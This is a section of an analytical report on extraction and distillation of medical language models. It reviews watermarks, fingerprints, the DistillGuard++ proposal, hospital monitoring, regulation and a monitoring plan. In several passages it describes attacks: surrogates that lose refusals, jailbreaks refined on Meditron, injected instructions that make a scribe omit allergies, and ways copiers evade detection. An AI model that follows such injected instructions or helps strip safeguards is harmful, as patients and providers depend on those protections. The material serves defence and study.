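A model trained on watermarked answers can pick up a weak version of the same preference. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) detected this training even when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark, with a probability below 1 in 100,000 of getting such a result by chance. That test required the suspect model's weights, and a tester who had only the model's answers would need more text. If a copy chose green fragments 51% of the time instead of 50%, reaching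 a *z* of 4 would take about 40,000 fragments. The tester would also have to avoid counting repeated phrases as separate evidence.

Traces of a watermark can survive ordinary distillation. Jahan and Sun write that watermarks degrade under distillation, but they offer no data. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, found that a copier who tried to remove the traces could do so thoroughly and still keep the abilities learned from the original. Watermarks are therefore more useful for detecting copiers who don't try to remove them, and the absence of a watermark doesn't show that a suspect model wasn't copied.

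Watermarking can have little effect on ordinary answers. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) compared watermarked and unmarked answers across nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini and found no significant difference in users' ratings. But ratings are a poor way to find clinical errors, so a medical vendor would have to repeat its safety tests with the watermark on. Clinical text also leaves less room for a watermark, because a drug name or dose has no harmless substitute.

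### Planted answers and behavioural fingerprints

A company can also plant unusual responses to a few selected questions and later check whether a suspect model repeats them. Mapmakers have similarly added fake streets to catch anyone who copies their maps.

In *DAWN*, Szyller, Atli and colleagues (2021) returned wrong answers to fewer than 0.5% of the queries used to copy an image classifier. A copy trained on those answers tends to repeat them, which makes it recognisable. In medicine, that rate would mean up to 50 deliberately wrong answers in every 10,000, which no hospital should accept. A vendor could instead plant harmless patterns, such as an unusual order for a list of common side effects, but a copy would probably lose these more easily in training.

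Planted patterns don't always pass to a copy, because the copier may never ask the questions that reveal them. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2021) reduced this problem in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* by making a classifier use the same internal features for its planted responses and its normal task. They could identify a copy with 95% confidence using fewer than 100 queries, and the original lost less than 0.81 percentage points of accuracy on average. They tested image and speech classifiers, so the figures may not hold for a model that writes free text.

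A behavioural fingerprint uses peculiarities the model already has, such as unusual mistakes, so it has no effect on answer quality. Suppose a vendor finds 200 questions that its model answers in a distinctive way, and unrelated models give the same answer 10% of the time. An unrelated model should match on about 20. The chance that it would match on 40 or more is roughly 1 in 50,000, assuming the matches are independent.

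Two models often share a mistake even though neither was copied from the other. They may have learned it from the same website or started from the same open model. The vendor should therefore compare the suspect with many independently developed medical models, including some built on the same base. In the Meditron experiment, the surrogate's answers were closer to those of its starting model, LLaMA-3, than to Meditron's, so a crude fingerprint could mislead.

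Fingerprints are more reliable for recognising an exact model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used a statistical test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to check whether companies hosting open models had altered them. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. It could help identify stolen weights, but a surrogate has different weights, so its answers should differ from the original's even though it is a copy.

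All these tests require access to the suspect model's answers, so they can't be run on a copy that someone uses privately. A match also can't show who collected the original model's answers, because the suspect model's developer may have trained it on text that someone else published.

### DistillGuard++

Jahan and Sun combine both kinds of defence in DistillGuard++, which would run behind a model's API. It has four main parts.

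| Part | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark-aware probes | Send prompts with rare or invented medical terms and check whether the model still refuses them | A model can lose refusals without copying anything |
| Prompt embedding analysis | Track how varied a user's queries are and how they move between topics | A shared hospital account also covers many topics |
| Refusal template entropy | Measure whether a model overuses certain stock refusals or has stopped using them | Unrelated models often refuse in similar words |
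| Shadow model divergence | Compare a suspect's answers to harmful requests with those of a safe model | A difference shows that the suspect is less safe, but not where it came from |

Entropy here measures variety. It is zero if every refusal uses the same sentence and rises as the wording becomes more varied.

DistillGuard++ would flag users who send many queries across several sensitive subjects, then limit their query rate, isolate them or moderate their requests. It would also log how answers to each user change over time, so staff could investigate later.

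The paper calls DistillGuard++ "lightweight and effective", but its main text and appendix report no detection rate or false alarm rate, so the design's effectiveness remains unproven. The appendix covers only types of harmful answer and examples of jailbreaks.

Parts of it would probably have missed the paper's own attack. One proposal flags prompts that resemble known harmful requests, but the attack used only harmless medical questions. Near matches between prompts and public exam questions would have been a better signal.

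Jahan and Sun also suggest hiding the probabilities a model assigns to each word fragment. Their attack never used these probabilities, so hiding them would not have stopped it. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability passed to other models through written reasoning alone. Hiding the probabilities would prevent hospitals from using Chauvin and colleagues' cheap check for unannounced model updates.

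Another proposal is to train copies on refusals as well as answers. This could make authorised distillation safer, but it does not help against copiers who do not want to keep the refusals.

A more basic problem is that the probes treat lost refusals as a sign of copying, when harmless fine-tuning can have the same effect. To test the probes properly, researchers would have to run them on surrogates and on medical models not trained on Meditron's answers. If both groups failed equally often, the probes could identify unsafe models but could not tell which were copies.

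## Changes to clinical monitoring when copying is cheap

Providers can't count on catching every copier or tracing every copy, so some surrogate medical models will probably circulate unnoticed. This affects some parts of a hospital's monitoring much more than others.

### Assurance does not extend to a copy

A safety case covers one model version, prompt, retrieval library and workflow, in a hospital whose staff review the output. A surrogate only approximates the model. It runs on someone else's machine, so its answers may reach patients without any clinician reading them, and the hospital cannot log them or switch the surrogate off.

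According to Griot and colleagues, Saint-Luc notified the Belgian medicines agency of its assistant as an in-house medical device, a category for devices that a health institution develops and uses internally. A copy used elsewhere would not have that regulatory status, however similar its answers were.

When a hospital fixes a fault in its model, such as the confusion over blood-thinner doses at Saint-Luc, the fix doesn't carry over to copies. A copy trained on the model's earlier answers may still have the fault.

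Jahan and Sun worry that people will use copies to diagnose or medicate themselves outside any regulated system. A hospital could also unknowingly buy a copy if a vendor built a cheap product on one and quoted the original model's test results. The hospital's best defence is to test the delivered product, which it should do anyway. The contract can also require the vendor to name the foundation model and the source of its fine-tuning data.

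### Practising attacks on a copy

A provider may notice someone who sends thousands of rewordings of a forbidden request, but an attacker with a copy of the model could test them all privately and send the original only the ones that worked on the copy. An attacker targeting a clinical system might look for a hidden instruction that makes the model leave allergies out of its summaries.

This works only if attacks transfer from the copy to the original. But Jahan and Sun refined their automated jailbreaks against the original, Meditron, before trying them on the copy, so their experiment doesn't show that a copy helps anyone attack the original.

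The surrogate might not have helped much. It gave unsafe answers more readily than Meditron, so a prompt that worked on it may still have been too weak to work on Meditron. An attacker can also practise on any open model, so a copy is useful only if it behaves more like the target than open models do.

### How much danger copies add to open models

The danger a copied model poses to the public depends on what people could already do without it. Saint-Luc runs its hospital-wide assistant on Qwen3-235B, which anyone can download, and Griot and colleagues say smaller models now perform comparably on many retrieval and summarisation tasks. Meditron's weights are also public, so people can get either Meditron or Qwen3-235B without using fake accounts.

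Open models don't reliably refuse harmful requests either. Untuned LLaMA-3 had a 46% violation rate. The Meditron experiment didn't establish that the surrogate gained medical ability, or that copying, rather than fine-tuning in general, made it less safe. It therefore gives little reason to think that copying Meditron added to the danger from models that were already public.

Protection against copying could matter more for a private model that is much better than any open one at something dangerous. Anthropic's warning about distillation concerns bioweapons and cyberattacks, where a provider's safeguards may block help that is hard to find elsewhere. Turning a consultation into a note is not a dangerous ability, so copying an AI scribe mainly costs its vendor money. A product that uses a leading foundation model to answer open-ended medical questions deserves more protection.

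### The hospital's own errors stay the same

Extraction collects a model's answers and leaves the model unchanged. If an AI scribe omits one allergy in 1,000, it will keep doing so however many copies exist. Hospitals therefore shouldn't take time away from reviewing notes to look for attempts to copy the model.

Copying can still interfere with care and monitoring indirectly. Saint-Luc's server handles about two requests a second under load, so the 48,000 queries used in the Meditron experiment would take up its full capacity for almost seven hours.

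A copier's queries could also distort quality checks. Saint-Luc's users sent about 127 messages a day on average. If a copier added 1,600 exam questions a day, it would account for more than nine in ten logged messages. A random sample would consist mostly of exam questions, so the measured error rate could fall even if the answers about patients did not improve. Staff need to remove suspicious traffic before they draw the sample.

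### Copying through a public API or a hospital system

Copiers can hide more easily among the customers of a public API. The campaigns Anthropic reported in February averaged roughly 670 exchanges per account. At that rate, 72 accounts could make 48,000 queries, and a large provider might not notice 72 new customers.

The same 48,000 queries would be hard to miss at Saint-Luc. They are 2.4 times the 20,225 messages that the hospital's users sent in five months. A user at the 90th percentile started two conversations a day. At the average of 1.4 messages per conversation, that user would need almost 50 years to send 48,000 queries.

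Clinicians open the assistant through Epic, which ties the session to a staff account and a selected patient and records access to the chart. The software then adds information about that patient to the prompt. Someone using the assistant to copy the model would therefore leave further evidence in the hospital's chart-access records. They might also collect patient information along with the answers, which would make the copying a privacy breach as well.

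Smaller-scale copying is harder to detect. The 1,000 answers behind Jahan and Sun's smallest surrogate equal only about eight days of Saint-Luc's traffic. One account that sent 1,000 queries in a month would still stand out, at about 12 times the rate of the 90th-percentile user. If the copier split those queries across 20 accounts, each would send fewer than two a day, but the copier would have to control 20 staff logins.

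These calculations use ordinary traffic figures, and nobody has tested detection at Saint-Luc. A closed system gives little protection if the product runs on a rented foundation model that copiers can query through a public API.

### Dividing the work

FDA's final guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), describes security as a responsibility that manufacturers share with healthcare facilities, healthcare providers and patients. In practice each task needs one owner, and it makes sense to choose whoever can see the relevant evidence.

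| Party | Useful evidence | Work it should own |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Traffic across many customers; payment and network data | Find coordinated accounts; warn vendors; announce model changes |
| Product vendor | What normal use of its product looks like; faults across hospitals | Block inputs the product was not built for; test suspected copies; fix faults |
| Deploying hospital | Staff identities, rotas and appointments; signed notes and patients' outcomes | Check unusual accounts; close leavers' accounts; review notes; decide when to stop using the tool |

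A vendor can't leave clinical safety to the model provider. Even if the provider submitted the master file the FDA has suggested, the device's sponsor would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

A hospital's own tests can look like model extraction, so the hospital also needs to tell its vendor about them. It should run its scripted consultations from a separate account and give the vendor the schedule, which the vendor can pass on to the model provider.

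### The conflict over keeping prompts

Detecting a slow copying campaign requires some record of past queries. But a clinical prompt can contain much of a patient's history, and a health contract may require the vendor or provider to delete the prompt as soon as the model has answered.

A provider might find coordinated traffic through evidence such as internet addresses and payment records, but without the text it might not recognise the traffic as copying. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

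As a compromise, software can record a query's length, general topic and similarity to published exam questions when it arrives, then delete the text. These features are less revealing than the prompt, but they are not anonymous if they are linked to a clinician and a time. Full embeddings need more care, because software can sometimes reconstruct parts of a text from them. Once the text is deleted, nobody can recheck old queries with a better detector.

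Another option is to keep the text briefly, but the time needed depends on traffic. A service with a million queries a day would fill one of the MMD detector's 1,500-query batches in about two minutes, while Saint-Luc would take 12 days.

The hospital can also run a copying detector on its own log, since it already needs to keep prompts to investigate faulty notes, and send the vendor a warning that contains no patient information. This is probably best for the hospital's own accounts, but it won't reveal a copying campaign spread across many customers' accounts, and a fraudulent customer won't report itself. The vendor therefore still needs some derived features from every customer.

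Contracts should define retention precisely. Griot and colleagues write that their application stores no persistent data outside its running session, yet they also classified conversations by title and first message. The first statement may refer only to data retrieved from the patient's record. The term "no retention" alone would leave the same doubt about what is kept. A clearer contract would let the hospital keep the full log, let the vendor and provider keep topic labels and counts for a fixed period, and require the hospital's permission before anyone else stores the text for an investigation.

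### The harm of slowing down a clinician

If a hospital with Saint-Luc's 1,028 users checked every account weekly, a false alarm rate of 1% would flag about 10 honest people a week. If those accounts were limited automatically, a doctor would sometimes lose the scribe partway through a consultation and have to write the rest of the note from memory. The FDA lists delayed diagnosis and treatment among the harms of cyberattacks, and a badly designed defence could cause the same delays.

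The security rule under HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, requires a procedure for getting necessary electronic patient information in an emergency (eCFR, *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*). This requirement doesn't guarantee access to a language model. But an unsigned draft may be the only record of a visit, so locking the scribe account could prevent another doctor from getting information they need.

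A person should contact the clinician before anyone restricts the account. Any limits needed in the meantime should apply to bulk requests, not open consultations. Waiting gives a real copier more answers, perhaps enough to build a crude copy of the model, but interrupting a consultation can harm a patient immediately.

### What security rules say about extraction

Of the main security rules, only a draft from the FDA clearly names the copying of models.

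| Rule | Status | Names model extraction? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices | Published January 2025; not final or binding | Yes, as "model inversion/stealing" |
| Section 524B of the US device law | In force for internet-connected devices that meet its definition | No |
| HIPAA security rule | In force | No |
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Due to apply to high-risk AI medical devices from August 2028 | No, but it covers "confidentiality attacks" |

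The FDA's draft describes attackers who use "forged or altered data" to replicate a model or infer details about it. The Meditron experiment doesn't fit this description well, because it used ordinary medical questions. The draft lists risks to the model's performance, intellectual property and privacy, but doesn't mention that a copy might answer dangerous requests that the original would refuse.

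The draft recommends at least fuzz testing, which sends malformed inputs, and penetration testing, in which authorised testers attack the system. Fuzz testing wouldn't reveal extraction, because a copier's questions are well formed. Penetration testing would reveal it only if the testers tried to copy the model. The draft also recommends access controls and encryption, but encryption can't stop a copier whose account lets them read the answers.

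The draft's advice on performance monitoring may be more useful here, because it suggests watching for shifts in the input data and changes in users' behaviour, and large-scale copying would cause both. However, the FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for devices that take the 510(k) route. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing the guidance is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027.

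Section 524B is binding and requires makers of the devices it covers to plan how they will find and fix security vulnerabilities after release, and to list their software components. Whether extraction counts as a vulnerability is debatable, because the product is answering questions as designed. Most AI scribes in the United States probably aren't medical devices, so neither this law nor the draft guidance would apply to them.

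HIPAA applies to AI scribes that handle patient data for US hospitals. Its technical safeguards cover access, audit records, data integrity, authentication and secure transmission. They protect patients' information, so they don't cover copying a model if no patient information is exposed. The required user identifiers and audit records are still useful for finding out who copied a model.

A proposed revision of the HIPAA rule would require organisations to list the AI tools that handle patient data and include them in risk analyses, according to JD Supra's *AI Meets HIPAA Security*. McGuireWoods, a law firm, points out that the government asked for more input on AI but did not propose new protections for it. The projected date for final action has moved from May 2026 to July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026).

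Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, makers must also guard against specific AI attacks, including poisoned training data and confidentiality attacks. Model extraction is arguably a confidentiality attack, but the article doesn't specify how much protection is enough. It also doesn't cover AI scribes that aren't high-risk.

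### A monitoring plan for one hospital scribe

The plan below is the author's synthesis. It has not been tested as a whole, and no regulator has endorsed it. It assumes a hospital that produces 100,000 notes a year with a rented scribe and keeps recordings for at least a week, with patients' consent. The thresholds are starting points for the hospital to adjust after measuring its own normal variation.

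| Signal | Owner | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy omitted in 300 scripted consultations, run weekly and after updates | Hospital safety lead | One omission; more than one | Rerun and investigate after one; suspend the scribe after more than one |
| Serious errors in 25 random signed notes a week, checked against recordings | Hospital clinicians | Six in 100 notes, if two are normal | Correct the notes, look for a shared cause and increase sampling |
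| Errors reported by staff | Hospital safety lead | 15 or more a month, or four or fewer, if 10 are normal | Investigate a rise; after a fall, check whether staff have stopped reporting |
| Serious harm that may involve a note | Hospital safety lead | One case | Save the log, search for similar notes, tell the vendor and make any required reports |
| Change to the model, prompt or speech recognition | Vendor | Any change | Give notice, let the hospital retest and keep the old version available |
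| Drafts with no matching appointment | Hospital IT security | More than 10 a day from one account | Call the clinician and check for phone visits or testing before restricting access |
| Inputs that closely match public exam questions | Vendor | 50 a week from one hospital | Check the testing schedule, then contact the hospital |
| Coordinated accounts across customers | Model provider | A group that stands out more than in 99% of past weeks | Check identities, warn the vendor and leave clinical answers unaltered |
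| Another product that may be a copy | Vendor | 40 matches on 200 distinctive questions, if 20 are normal | Compare more models; if the match holds up, warn hospitals |

The limit of six serious errors in 100 notes would give a false alarm about once every five years. If the true error rate rose from 2% to 5%, monthly checks would take two to three months on average to detect it. The scripted tests are meant to catch known hazards sooner.

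The appointment check uses information that only the hospital has. Someone trying to copy the model by feeding exam questions or invented conversations into the scribe would produce drafts that match no patient visit. The check doesn't require prompt text, so it would work even if the contract forbids the vendor from keeping it.

A small hospital may not have enough staff for the whole plan. It should prioritize the scripted tests, note reviews and investigation of harm, and rely on the vendor and provider to look for copying.
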